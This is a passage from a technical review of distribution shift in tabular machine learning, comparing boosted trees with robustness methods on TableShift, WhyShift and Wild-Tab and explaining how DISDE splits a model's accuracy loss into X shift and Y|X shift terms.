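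A larger limitation is that the study has no test resembling a new state or hospital. The test rows come from the same population as the training rows, and every group appears in both. Evaluating on a single group is an extreme change in the population's proportions, and it is an X shift because race and sex are among the columns. Liu and colleagues' results on demographic splits, described earlier, suggest that such changes are mild. The 2022 study therefore supports using trees when the concern is a minority group within known data, but it is much weaker evidence for using them on a population the model has never seen.

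### Nineteen methods on TableShift

TableShift tests that second case, since it uses no target rows for training or tuning. Its 19 methods include XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a plain neural network. Five others are neural networks designed for tables, such as FT-Transformer, which adapts the architecture used in language models. The remaining ten are robustness methods: two forms of DRO, two methods for label shift, and six domain generalization methods, including IRM, DANN, CORAL and VReX.

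Gardner and colleagues found that no method consistently outperformed the three boosted tree libraries. In one summary, they divided each method's target accuracy on each task by the best target accuracy any method reached on that task, then averaged the results over tasks. CatBoost came first with 99.4%, followed by FT-Transformer with 96.8%, and XGBoost and LightGBM with 96.4% each. Part of CatBoost's lead comes from the credit task, where it classified 58.2% of target applicants correctly. Most other methods scored 43.1% on that task, the same as predicting the more common source label for every applicant.

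#### A smaller gap with worse accuracy

The appendix gives average accuracies for the tasks that have several training domains. XGBoost and DRO both completed all ten of these tasks:

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.7% | 78.3% | −7.4 |
| DRO | 84.3% | 77.3% | −7.0 |

For every 1,000 people in the target, XGBoost makes 217 mistakes and DRO makes 227. DRO has the smaller gap between source and target accuracy only because it was less accurate in the source. A developer who ranked methods by their gaps would therefore choose DRO, even though it makes more mistakes in the target.

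Gardner and colleagues report that robustness methods generally narrow the gap by lowering ID accuracy, not by raising OOD accuracy. The appendix averages seem to show this clearly, but they don't all cover the same tasks. Group DRO averages 83.2% ID and 79.1% OOD, a gap of −4.1 points. Its average leaves out ASSISTments, the tutoring task, as do those of the domain generalization methods, because training with more than 700 schools as separate domains was impractical. Every method that did run on ASSISTments lost between 33 and 38 points there, which makes the average gaps of those methods look much worse.

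Nine tasks remain when ASSISTments is left out for everyone. The per-task scores give these averages, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | −3.5 |
| XGBoost | 84.9% | 80.5% | −4.5 |
| LightGBM | 84.7% | 80.3% | −4.4 |
| Plain neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | −4.0 |
| DRO | 83.3% | 79.4% | −3.9 |
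| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | −4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | −4.7 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | −5.1 |
| VReX | 78.6% | 72.0% | −6.6 |

When the methods are compared on equal terms, most of the narrowing of the gap disappears. DRO and group DRO still have slightly smaller gaps than XGBoost, but so does the same neural network trained without a robust objective, so the robust objectives have no visible effect. CORAL, IRM and VReX have lower source accuracy and larger gaps. CatBoost has the smallest gap and the best target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues call their evidence for narrower gaps weak, and it is even weaker on these nine tasks.

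#### How much the intensive-care tasks matter

The lead of XGBoost and LightGBM in this table also depends on two tasks involving intensive care patients. The datasets for these tasks have a very large number of columns but fewer than 9,000 training rows. On both tasks, the plain neural network and all the robustness methods scored roughly the same as always predicting "no". In predicting stays of more than three days, for example, group DRO was right for 54.4% of target patients and CatBoost for 67.4%.

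Over the other seven tasks, the average target accuracy is 82.7% for CatBoost, 82.0% for the plain neural network, 81.8% for DRO, 81.4% for group DRO, 81.3% for XGBoost and 81.2% for LightGBM. CatBoost is still the most accurate, but XGBoost and LightGBM no longer beat DRO. Boosted trees therefore usually perform about as well as robustness methods, and are clearly better on some tables where neural networks do poorly.

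TableShift chose the most harmful split, measuring the harm with XGBoost and LightGBM but not with CatBoost. This may also have put the first two libraries at a disadvantage, and may be part of the reason CatBoost did better than them.

#### Failures and exceptions on single tasks

Some methods failed completely on individual tasks, which the averages don't show. On the hypertension task, DRO scored 59.8% in the source and 41.6% in the target, exactly what a constant "no" would score, while LightGBM scored 67.8% and 63.4%. One of the methods against label shift applies group DRO to two groups, the people with the outcome and the people without it. On the public insurance task, which has the largest label shift in the benchmark, this method also scored the same as a constant "no", 36.4% in the target, while CatBoost reached 69.0%.

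On the unemployment task, VReX was less accurate than simply predicting that nobody is unemployed. That prediction would be correct for 96.6% of people in the source data and 94.8% in the target data, while VReX's accuracy was 87.3% and 80.0%.

Robustness methods sometimes did well. On the income task, DRO was right for 81.8% of people in New England, compared with 79.2% for XGBoost. CatBoost scored 81.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from DRO's score. On public insurance, DRO beat the plain neural network by 3.5 points but remained more than 4 points behind CatBoost. A developer with labelled rows from the target could find such cases, but someone choosing a method in advance has little evidence to guide the choice.

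Gardner and colleagues also tested whether robust objectives would work better with stronger networks. They combined group DRO with FT-Transformer and two other architectures on five tasks, and found little or no evidence that group DRO reduced the gaps. Accuracy in the target was about the same as or lower than with ordinary training.

### Twenty-two methods on WhyShift

On WhyShift, where each model has only one source domain to learn from, Liu and colleagues compared five types of method:

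- three basic models, namely logistic regression, support vector machines and a plain neural network
- three tree ensembles, namely XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests
- five forms of DRO, all of which train a neural network
- six balancing methods, most of which reweight or drop training rows, for instance to make both outcomes equally common
- five fairness methods.

The balancing and fairness methods in WhyShift used XGBoost as their underlying model. This makes it a useful complement to TableShift, where all the robustness methods train neural networks.

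Trees were competitive in the target in six of the seven featured pairs, but they lost at least as much accuracy as other methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that trees are no more robust by this measure, and that they may do better in the target because they fit the source better.

DRO was competitive in three of the seven pairs: mobility from Mississippi to Hawaii, taxi rides from New York City to Bogotá, and the artificial shift from younger to older Californians. It fell behind in the other four. Its accuracy also varied widely with its settings, which the researchers chose using only source data. When they allowed validation data from the target, DRO improved markedly in the Puerto Rico transfer.

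Balancing and fairness methods performed much like ordinary XGBoost. They depended heavily on their settings, but tuning them on target data did not help much. Since the trees stayed the same and only the weights or constraints changed, the results are evidence that such changes do little against these shifts. The evidence is weaker for worst-case training, which none of these methods fully implements.

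The choice of groups makes part of the comparison less informative. Some methods must be given groups to balance or protect, and Liu and colleagues used sex for the census tasks. Group DRO then guards against a change in the proportion of men and women. Puerto Rico differs from California in many other ways, so there is little reason to expect that protection to help. TableShift used the training regions or institutions as groups, which is closer to the actual shift, but group DRO did no better there.

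#### The 2025 revision

These results are from the 2023 version of WhyShift. For the August 2025 version, Wang and colleagues tested 45 methods in about 90,000 configurations. They again found that robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones. In a closer look at DRO, they found that the underlying model type and how settings were chosen mattered more than which distributions the method guards against.

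The 2025 version adds many methods but not many more configurations. It has about 2,000 configurations per method, compared with about 3,900 in the 2023 version, which had over 86,000 for 22 methods. If the researchers counted the same way both times, the average method received about half as much tuning. That matters for DRO in particular, because its accuracy depended heavily on its settings in 2023. Still, the revision confirms the earlier finding over a wider range of methods.

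*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes a comparison of older methods on transfers between US states. An ordinary neural network scored higher on average than CVaR-DRO and a related form of DRO. This adds modest support to the earlier findings, since the transfers involve only a few states.

### Ship power and weather in Wild-Tab

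All the tasks so far have a yes-or-no outcome. Kolesnikov used the three datasets in Wild-Tab to test whether robustness methods do better when the outcome is a number. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the prediction and the true value, so lower is better.

In two of the three datasets, the task is to predict a cargo ship's power use from 10 measurements, such as weather and operating conditions. One is synthetic and the other comes from sensors on a real ship, and each has about 550,000 rows. In the third, which has 4.4 million rows, the task is to predict the air temperature at a given place and time from 123 weather features.

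Each dataset combines two kinds of change, in time and in conditions. Kolesnikov divided the rows by time into training, validation and test periods, then split the validation and test periods into conditions like those in training and conditions unlike them. The unfamiliar conditions are different wind speeds for the ship data and different climates for the weather data. An ordinary neural network's errors were larger under unfamiliar conditions by 6.6% on the synthetic ship data, 28.6% on the weather data and 58.3% on the real ship data.

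The ten methods are ordinary training (ERM) and nine alternatives, all applied to the same plain neural network. Some also appear in TableShift. One that does not is IB-IRM, which adds to IRM a limit on how much information the learned representation keeps. The table gives errors for eight of the ten methods in the test period under unfamiliar conditions.

| Method | Synthetic ship (kW) | Real ship (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
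|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
| CORAL | 916 | 1,679 | 1.741 |
| MMD | 917 | 1,579 | 1.737 |
| Group DRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |
| IRM | 934 | 1,782 | 1.737 |
| VReX | 1,094 | 1,628 | 1.739 |
| DANN | 1,029 | 1,714 | 1.770 |
| IB-IRM | 1,136 | 1,531 | 1.759 |

(MMD, like CORAL, makes the learned features look alike across domains, but compares more than their means and covariances.)

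ERM does not have the lowest error on any of the three datasets, but no alternative beats it by much. CORAL's error on the synthetic ship is 1.7% lower than ERM's, and group DRO's error on temperature is lower by less than a hundredth of a degree. IB-IRM has the lowest error on the real ship and the highest on the synthetic one. Its 45 kW lead over ERM on the real ship is doubtful, because ERM's result varied by about 133 kW over three runs. MMD is the most consistent alternative, ahead of ERM on two datasets and level with it on the third.

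Wild-Tab chose configurations using validation rows from unfamiliar conditions, whereas the other benchmarks used source data. This should favour the robustness methods, but the advantage was limited because performance under one shift poorly predicted performance under the next. On the real ship data, ERM, IB-IRM and group DRO had nearly equal validation errors of 628, 632 and 635 kW, but in the test period group DRO's error was about 250 kW higher than IB-IRM's.

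The methods were also tuned less than in the other studies, with only 20 configurations each. Kolesnikov concludes that the alternatives would need substantial changes to clearly beat ERM.

IRM and related methods look for relationships that stay the same across domains, which is also the idea behind predicting from causes alone. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested causal techniques on many tabular datasets and found no practical way to use them to improve accuracy in new domains. It concludes that proponents of these techniques should now supply real datasets on which the techniques succeed. The finding doesn't refute the theory, because the conditions it requires may not hold in such datasets.

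### Models and objectives that changed together

A DRO network may do worse than XGBoost because training for the worst case is a poor objective for these shifts, or because a neural network is a poor model for these tables. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they could not separate the two explanations. The standard DRO algorithms adjust a model in small continuous steps, which the usual procedures for growing trees don't allow, so every DRO method in the 2022 study, in TableShift and in the 2023 version of WhyShift trained a neural network.

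Some of the experiments change only one thing at a time. TableShift and Wild-Tab both compare objectives on the same kind of network, and ordinary training did about as well as DRO and better than most domain generalization methods. WhyShift keeps XGBoost and reweights the training rows, with little effect. The least-tested combination is boosted trees with a true worst-case objective. Until researchers test it widely, the results support starting with boosted trees more strongly than they support a general claim that worst-case training doesn't help.

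The four studies are also not independent confirmations. One team ran the first two, and Wang and colleagues took most of WhyShift's ranges of settings from that team's 2022 study. If those ranges were unsuitable for DRO, the problem would have carried over to WhyShift. All three studies with boosted trees also rely partly on the same census survey. Gardner and colleagues limited their 2022 conclusion to commonly used configurations and did not rule out that others would match XGBoost.

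The main comparisons of trees with other methods are based on accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. A hospital may care more about whether a model ranks patients correctly by risk, and a lender about whether its probabilities are accurate. Methods that tied on TableShift's childhood lead task may have ranked the children very differently. The 2022 study found that a robust method could do well on one measure and badly on another, so a comparison based on rankings or probabilities might put the methods in a different order.

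## How a loss of accuracy is split into X shift and Y|X shift

A developer whose model loses ten points of accuracy in a new state can't tell from that number alone whether to reweight the old data, gather new rows or look for a missing column. Cai and colleagues developed DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition) to split this shift gap into terms that suggest different remedies. The method needs a trained model, labelled source rows that the model has not seen, and labelled target rows. It can be used even when there are too few target rows to train a new model.

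### From one gap to three terms

DISDE starts from the conditional risk, which is the model's average loss on rows with the same features:

$$R_P(x)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x],\qquad R_Q(x)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, $R_P(x)$ is the error rate among source rows with features $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ is the error rate among target rows with the same features. The model makes the same prediction for both, so the two rates can differ only if $p(y\mid x)$ does. Each population's overall error is its own error rate averaged over its own distribution of $x$. Error can therefore rise because the distribution of $x$ changed, because the rates changed, or for both reasons.

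To isolate a Y|X shift, an analyst has to compare $R_P$ and $R_Q$ over the same mix of rows. Since that is possible only for kinds of rows found in both populations, Cai and colleagues make the comparison on a shared distribution $S$, with density

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

This density is zero wherever either population has no rows. Where a kind of row is common in one population and rare in the other, the fraction is close to the smaller density, so those rows get little weight. If the two mixes are identical, $S$ equals both.

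Inserting $S$ between source and target gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]={}&\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) && \text{X shift, source to shared}\\
&+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]\big) && \text{Y|X shift}\\
&+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big) && \text{X shift, shared to target.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The averages over $S$ cancel, so the three terms always add up to the whole change in error.

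Suppose a developer trains an employment model in West Virginia and uses it in Maryland. The source-to-shared term measures the loss of accuracy when the mix of people changes but the error rate for each kind of person stays the same as in West Virginia. It is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model was often wrong in West Virginia. The training data includes such people, so giving them more weight in training may be enough to fix the problem.

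The Y|X term keeps the mix fixed and changes the error rates. It is large if people with the same recorded features have different chances of a job in the two states, and that difference makes this model less accurate. In that case, the developer may need many labelled rows from Maryland, or a new column that explains the difference.

The shared-to-target term is the change in average error when the mix of people changes from the shared distribution to Maryland's own, with Maryland's error rates held fixed. It is large if the model does badly on people who are common in Maryland and rare or absent in West Virginia. Reweighting can't help much when the West Virginia data has few or no rows for these people, so Cai and colleagues suggest surveying them.

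### A worked example

Suppose a single feature has two values, $a$ and $b$. In the source, 80% of rows have value $a$, and the model's error rates are 10% for $a$ and 30% for $b$. In the target, only 40% have value $a$, and the error rates are 20% for $a$ and 40% for $b$. The shared density is proportional to $0.8\times0.4/1.2=0.267$ for $a$ and $0.2\times0.6/0.8=0.150$ for $b$. Scaling these to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36.

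| Mix of rows | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Error with source rates | Error with target rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.240 |
| Shared | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.172 | 0.272 |
| Target | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.220 | 0.320 |

DISDE splits the rise of 0.180, from 0.140 to 0.320, into three parts. X shift from source to shared adds 0.032, which brings the value to 0.172. Y|X shift then adds 0.100, which brings it to 0.272, and X shift from shared to target adds the remaining 0.048.

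An analyst could also switch from source to target error rates in the top or bottom row. In this example the choice of row makes no difference, because the error rate rises by ten points for both values. If the target error rate for $b$ were 60% instead of 40%, however, the total rise would be 0.300, and the Y|X part would be 0.140 in the top row, 0.172 in the middle and 0.220 at the bottom. Y|X shift would then account for 47%, 57% or 73% of the same loss, so the choice of row would even determine which kind of shift is larger. No split is uniquely correct when changes in the mix and the rates reinforce each other.

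### Estimating the terms from data

Real tables have too many combinations of features to count each one. Cai and colleagues avoid this by training a second model, the domain classifier, to tell source rows from target rows by their features alone. Its output $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a row with features $x$ came from the target. With equal numbers of rows from each population, that probability is

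$$\pi(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is also, up to a constant, the weight that turns source rows into a sample from $S$. Target rows get the weight $1-\pi(x)$. In the worked example $\pi$ is 1/3 for $a$ and 3/4 for $b$. Multiplying the source shares by these weights gives 0.267 and 0.150, the same figures as before. The rows that count most are those that look typical of the other population.

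If the samples differ in size, $\pi$ also reflects that difference. With $\alpha$ as the target's share of all the rows, the corrected weights are

$$w_P=\frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)},\qquad w_Q=\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

The analyst then computes four averages of the loss, an ordinary and a weighted one for each population, and subtracts them in sequence. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used to estimate the weights. Cai and colleagues used random forests on census data, while Liu and colleagues used XGBoost when they applied DISDE to WhyShift.

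The classifier must not score the rows it trained on, because it could memorize where they came from. Cai and colleagues divide the rows into parts, train the classifier on all but one part and apply it to the part left out. They repeat this until every row has a weight. The quality of the weights still depends on how accurate the classifier's probabilities are. A simple check is to compare their average with the actual share of target rows.

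To get confidence intervals, the analyst can repeat the whole procedure on many random samples of the data and measure how much the terms vary. Cai and colleagues proved that this works for samples of half the data, under conditions that include $\pi(x)$ being bounded away from 0 and 1. They recommend the ordinary bootstrap, which draws full-sized samples with replacement. They conjecture that it is also valid, and found that it gave similar results.

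### Three tests on employment data

Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on a random forest that predicts employment from the 2018 folktables data, under shifts they had partly designed. The terms below are in percentage points of error, with bootstrap standard errors in brackets.

| Source | Target | X shift, source to shared | Y\|X shift | X shift, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education columns removed | Maryland | 0.78 (0.66) | 6.29 (0.97) | 1.35 (0.68) |
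| Only people aged up to 25 | All ages | 0.23 (0.38) | −0.01 (0.43) | 17.21 (0.33) |
| Too many people aged up to 25 | All ages | 2.03 (0.79) | 0.27 (0.97) | 5.15 (0.64) |

For the first test, Cai and colleagues removed educational attainment from the table. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so it works like fluency in the earlier example of graduates. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributes about three quarters of the loss to Y|X shift. When they restored the education data and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

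This is a realistic use of the method, but it can't show that 6.29 is the right number, because the two states differ in more than education. Cai and colleagues also knew which column was missing. Another developer using DISDE would learn that people with the same features have different outcomes in Maryland, but not which column would explain the difference.

The two age experiments are a stricter check. In both, the source and target come from the same population and differ only in how the researchers selected people by age, which is a column in the table. The true Y|X term is therefore zero, and both estimates are well within one standard error of zero.

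The remedies are less clear-cut than the split between X and Y|X. In the experiment with only young people, nearly all the loss was in the shared-to-target term, which suggests collecting data on older people. Doing so raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. In the experiment with too many young people, more than two thirds of the loss was also in that term, which by the same logic suggests collecting new data, but Cai and colleagues instead reweighted the existing rows, and accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. They call the division between the two X terms somewhat arbitrary and advise treating them as similar in practice. An analyst can still judge from the overlap between the populations whether there are enough source rows to reweight.

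### What the answer depends on

#### The model and the loss

DISDE measures how a shift affects one particular model, so the same shift can harm one model and help another. In Target B of the invented hospital, only the readmission rate of older patients changed. The error rate of a model that predicts "no readmission" for everyone rises by six points, all due to Y|X shift. The error rate of a worse model, which predicts readmission for every older patient, falls by six points, also because of the Y|X shift.

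A large Y|X term also doesn't guarantee that new target data will help. In Target B, "no readmission" is still the best prediction, so retraining there would change nothing. A new column might help if it identified which older patients are likely to return.

X terms can likewise reflect people who are hard for any model to predict. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on all ages, then compared its accuracy for people up to 25 with its accuracy for people of 18 and over. The shared distribution is roughly the people aged 18 to 25. The model does worse on them than on either full group, since children under 18 mostly don't work, while young adults may be either studying or employed. The two X terms therefore have opposite signs. To find out how much of the error is avoidable, Cai and colleagues also trained a model for each group and decomposed the difference between the original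 model and these better ones. This difference grew in both X terms, including the one in which the original model's accuracy improved.

A statement such as "60% of the loss" also makes sense only when the two terms have the same sign. In Target C of the hospital example, a model that always predicts "no" has the same 20% error rate as in the source, so there is no loss to split. DISDE still attributes a 5.1-point rise in error to X shift and a 5.1-point fall to Y|X shift, so it can reveal shifts that cancel out.

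#### The features

Adding or removing a column can move a loss from one term to another, as restoring education did. Changing how a model represents its inputs can do the same. Cai and colleagues showed this with satellite images, on which ordinary training and a version of DANN that also trained on unlabelled target images both did worse on later years. DANN made the inputs look alike but did not make them equally informative about the label. When the researchers decomposed the loss using each network's learned features, the X terms came to 7.4 points for ordinary training and 1.7 for DANN. The Y|X term rose from zero to 5.3 points, and the total loss hardly changed.

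#### The shared distribution

Other formulas for $S$ are possible. Cai and colleagues also tried making $s(x)$ proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, and the employment results were similar. In the altered worked example, this formula gives a Y|X term of 0.167 instead of 0.172.

Another option is to keep only rows whose two densities are within a set ratio of each other, and to weight them by $p(x)+q(x)$. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. In the altered example, a cut-off of 3 keeps both values and gives a Y|X term of 0.180, while a cut-off of 2.5 drops $b$ and gives 0.100. Cai and colleagues advise against this version. They also reject a formula meant to minimize the worst-case variance, because it failed to reflect the known X shift in the experiment with too many young people.

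#### The overlap between the populations

If the domain classifier can confidently identify the origin of nearly every row, the two populations overlap little. The weighted averages then rest on a few unusual rows and have wide confidence intervals. A column that names the state or hospital would remove all overlap, so the analyst must leave it out. More informative columns can also reduce overlap, but they are the most likely to explain a Y|X shift.

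Low overlap also affects what the terms mean. Suppose the source sample contains no older people, and their chance of employment in the target differs from what it would have been in the source. DISDE has no source employment rate to compare with theirs, so it counts any extra error on them as X shift, in the shared-to-target term. A small Y|X term therefore means that the relation between X and Y is similar for people whose X values occur in both samples, but it is not evidence about anyone else.

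DISDE needs target labels, so it can't diagnose a model before outcomes are known. It also handles only one source and one target at a time. The formula applies to metrics that are averages over rows, such as accuracy, so metrics like worst-group accuracy don't fit it directly.

### Splitting the loss by column or by cause

A developer who learns that most of a loss is Y|X shift will want to know which columns are involved. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) extend the split to address this in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. They first apply the source's error rates to the target's mix of rows, then switch to the target's error rates, without using a shared distribution. In the worked example, this means moving down the left-hand error column and then across the bottom row. The method requires the source to contain every kind of row found in the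 target, a stronger condition than DISDE's.

The method then divides each part among individual columns. For Y|X shift, it starts with each person's risk in the source data and adjusts it using a chosen set of columns. The change in error varies from person to person, and the method measures how much of that variation the adjustment explains. A column's share is its Shapley value, the average improvement it brings when added to every possible set of the other columns. The method also gives confidence intervals for these shares.

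Feng and colleagues tried it on two real shifts:

- A boosted tree model of hospital readmission, trained on general patients, fell from 70% accuracy to 53% on patients with heart failure. The loss was mainly X shift. Nearly every column had a significantly different average, but two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health had the highest estimated contributions. Clinicians found this plausible, since over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.
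- A neural network that predicts public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly through Y|X shift. Income mattered significantly more than any other column. Feng and colleagues suggest differences in the cost of living. State rules on who qualifies, which depend on income, are another plausible cause.

In both cases, the split by column narrows the search for a cause but doesn't establish one. A column can rank highly because its effect changed, because people recorded it differently, or because it is a proxy for a variable missing from the table.

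Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, instead attribute a loss to causal mechanisms. The analyst supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Each variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes, and any mechanism can switch from its source version to its target version. Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's performance under each combination of old and new mechanisms by reweighting source rows, then average each mechanism's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. In the altered worked example, Y|X shift contributed 0.140 or 0.220 depending on the order, so their method would give the average, 0.180.

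The graph matters because the same data can have different explanations. In the earlier fever example, the infection rate rises from 10% to 30%, while the fever rates among infected and uninfected people stay fixed. The error rate of a model that always predicts "not infected" therefore rises by 20 points. DISDE attributes 8.3 of these points to X shift and 11.7 to Y|X shift. If infection causes fever in the graph, Zhang and colleagues' method attributes all 20 points to the change in the infection rate. Cai and colleagues' formula gives the same result if the analyst puts $y$ in place of $x$, but the analyst can't tell from the data alone whether to do so.

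Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They had removed older patients from the source data to create a known shift. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to age, and adding older patients to the training data removed 36.6% of the rise. The method makes the strong assumptions that the graph is correct, the table includes every relevant variable, and the source covers everything in the target. Missing columns, a main suspected cause of Y|X shift in tables, violate the second assumption.

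### Work from 2025 and 2026

An average can hide a large loss of accuracy in a small subgroup. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore test whether X shift or Y|X shift causes an unacceptably large loss in any subgroup. If so, they test whether a shift in a few specific columns can explain it. Their method, SHIFT, starts from the same split into X shift and Y|X shift as Feng and colleagues' method, and suggests repairs aimed at the affected subgroup.

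Other recent work measures the shift itself instead of its effect on a model. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) splits the distance between two distributions into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the relation between inputs and outcome. It criticizes methods that train a model on each dataset and swap them, because a swapped model may be wrong only because its training data lacked similar rows, and this error can look like a Y|X shift. In its tests, only the new measure and one related estimator cleanly distinguished the two kinds of shift. Such a distance can detect a change before anyone has chosen a model, but as Feng and colleagues point out, a large shift in a column does little damage if the model hardly uses that column.

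Lenders often judge a model by the KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who repay. DISDE doesn't apply to it directly because it isn't an average over rows. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a sequence of checks for a fall in this statistic. A bank first tests whether a changed composition of borrowers explains the fall, then whether X shift does, and attributes whatever remains to a changed relation between features and default. This order is practical, but if the reweighting used to test for X shift is poor because few past borrowers resemble the new ones, the part of the fall it fails to explain will also be attributed to a changed relation. DISDE would attribute the extra error on these borrowers to X shift, so the two approaches can give opposite diagnoses of the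 same loans.

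## Which kind of shift accounts for the losses

WhyShift and TableShift seem to attribute the losses to different kinds of shift. In WhyShift, Y|X shift accounts for the larger part of most big losses. In TableShift, losses tend to be bigger where the overall frequency of the outcome changed more, and they have no clear relation to Y|X shift. Both results can be right, because the two benchmarks split their data differently and measured different things.

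### Seven transfers taken apart

Liu and colleagues tuned XGBoost on each source, measured how much accuracy it lost on the target, and split the loss with DISDE. They added the two X terms, so each loss has two parts, X and Y|X. For each of the seven featured pairs, the table gives the Y|X part as a share of the loss and in accuracy points.

| Outcome | Source → target | Loss (points) | Y\|X share | Y\|X shift (points) | X shift (points) |
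|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Same address a year ago | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
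| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.0 | 11.2 |

Y|X shift accounts for the larger part of the loss in all five transfers between places. The taxi data has only seven columns, which describe location and time, so if the same trip takes longer in Bogotá because of heavier traffic, the difference appears as a Y|X shift.

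The workers in the Californian and Puerto Rican data are very similar in race and sex. White men, for example, are 33% of the Californians and 35% of the Puerto Ricans, and no combination of race and sex differs by much more than three points. Yet 41% of the Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. The two groups may differ more in schooling or occupation, but DISDE attributes only 1.1 points of the loss to all such recorded differences.

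The last pair shows that X shift alone can lower performance as much as a move to Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the source from Californians aged 25 or younger and 80% of the target from older Californians. Everyone lives in the same state, and age is one of the columns, so there is little reason for the relation between the columns and income to change.

### How often Y|X shift is the larger part

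Most of these seven pairs are hand-picked, so they can't show how common each kind of shift is. Liu and colleagues therefore also examined every pair in the featured settings with a loss above 8 points. Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The main text wrongly applies these percentages to all 169 pairs, but they fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47.

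The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 80%, also for 169 pairs, and the published version still contains it. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk from 2024, repeated that number. It may come from another count in the appendix, which covers all 22 settings and every loss above 5 points. The entries add up to 280 of 350 pairs, or exactly 80%. One entry must be wrong, however, because it lists 31 targets for the model trained on Californian accidents, and only 13 exist. Without that entry the total is 271 of 319, or 85%:

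| Transfers | Columns | Losses above 5 points | Mostly Y\|X shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 9 | 69 | 67 (97%) |
| Public coverage, between states | 18 | 115 | 104 (90%) |
| Mobility, between states | 21 | 99 | 84 (85%) |
| Taxi rides, between cities | 7 | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Accidents, between states (without California) | 47 | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Public coverage, to later years | 18 | 4 | 0 |
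| Income, artificial age shifts | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 319 losses, 283 come from the three census tasks, so the overall percentage mostly describes transfers between states in one American survey. The main text reports that X shift is prominent only in changes over time, but in the appendix it is also the larger part of most losses for accident models trained in Florida or Minnesota.

The 319 losses are also not independent, because each source state in the census tasks has 50 targets and anything unusual about that state affects all of them. Public coverage is probably an example. By 2018, Indiana and most other states had extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to more adults. Nebraska, Florida and Texas had not. A model trained in one of those three states learns a stricter rule than most other states apply. That would help explain why such models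 lost more than 5 points in 29 to 39 of the 50 targets, while a model trained in Indiana did so in only 13. If so, this one policy difference produced many of the 104 losses in the table.

DISDE attributes most of the loss between 2010 and 2017 to X shift. This is surprising because New York and California both expanded Medicaid in 2014, which should have produced a Y|X shift. One possible explanation is that DISDE counts extra error as X shift when it occurs among people with few counterparts in the source data.

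#### More columns, less Y|X shift

Among the transfers between states, the proportion of mostly-Y|X losses falls as the number of columns rises, from 97% with nine columns to 48% with 47. Missing columns would produce this pattern, because a table that records more about each person or accident leaves less to hidden causes. But extra columns also make it easier to tell source rows from target rows, which leaves DISDE less overlap in which to find a Y|X shift. The tasks also differ in other ways, and four tasks are too few to separate these explanations. The later-year transfers for public coverage are another reason for caution, since they use the same 18 columns as the transfers between states, yet none of their losses is mostly Y|X shift.

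#### How firm the shares are

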